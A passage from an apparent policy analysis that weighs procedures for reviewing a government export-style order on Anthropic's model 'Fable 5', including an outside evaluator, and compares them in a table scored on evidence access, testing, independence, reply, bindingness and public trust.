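**An outside evaluator** that had already tested Fable 5 could start immediately and might answer the first two questions in one or two weeks. It would see the model and Amazon's paper, but probably not the NSA's results. Anthropic would control its access, and the Commerce Department could ignore its report.

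The obvious candidate to examine the model, the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the safeguards before launch. But the order applied to foreigners, so the institute's staff would have needed an American licence to test the model again. Foreign members of an expert panel would face the same problem. An order that restricts a model should therefore exempt the people who have to examine it.

The table shows how well each procedure would have handled this dispute, scored on the six tests from the opening section. The last row shows the scores for how the dispute was actually handled.

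| Procedure | Sees the decisive evidence? | Can test it? | Independent? | Can the losing side answer? | Binding? | Can outsiders trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets claim | Partly: the judge may read it, but only to rule on secrecy | No: nobody runs the model | Yes: a judge decides | No: Anthropic cannot see the secret tests | Partly: it settles secrecy, not danger | No: the public gets only a general explanation |
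| Judge alone | Yes: the judge can demand the whole file | Partly: the judge can question testers but has no laboratory | Yes: a judge decides | No: Anthropic cannot answer the secret part | Yes: the judge can uphold or cancel the order | Partly: the ruling is public but key reasons may not be |
| Special advocate | Yes: the judge and advocate read the file | Partly: the advocate needs a technical adviser | Yes: a judge decides after hearing a challenge | Partly: Anthropic gets a gist and a representative | Yes: the judge can uphold or cancel the order | Partly: there is an open judgment and a closed one |
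| Protective order | Partly: the court sees company secrets, not classified tests | Yes: experts can run all the models | Yes: a judge or jury decides | Yes: each side's lawyers and experts can respond | Partly: it binds the parties, not the Commerce Department | Partly: the public sees redacted evidence |
| Neutral expert panel | Partly: both sides must agree to share | Yes: members can test hard flaws too | Partly: few experts have no ties to either side | Partly: only if the panel's terms allow replies | Partly: only if both sides agree in advance | Yes: it can publish its question, methods and dissents |
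| Outside evaluator | Partly: it sees Anthropic's evidence, not the NSA's | Yes: it can run the model | Partly: Anthropic controls access | Partly: Anthropic can comment, but officials have no set role | No: either side can ignore the report | Partly: Anthropic may redact it |
| The June negotiation | No: no neutral party took part | No: only the two sides ran tests | No: officials judged their own order | Partly: Anthropic could argue, but got few details at first | Partly: Lutnick lifted the controls but could reimpose them | No: officials published neither tests nor criteria |
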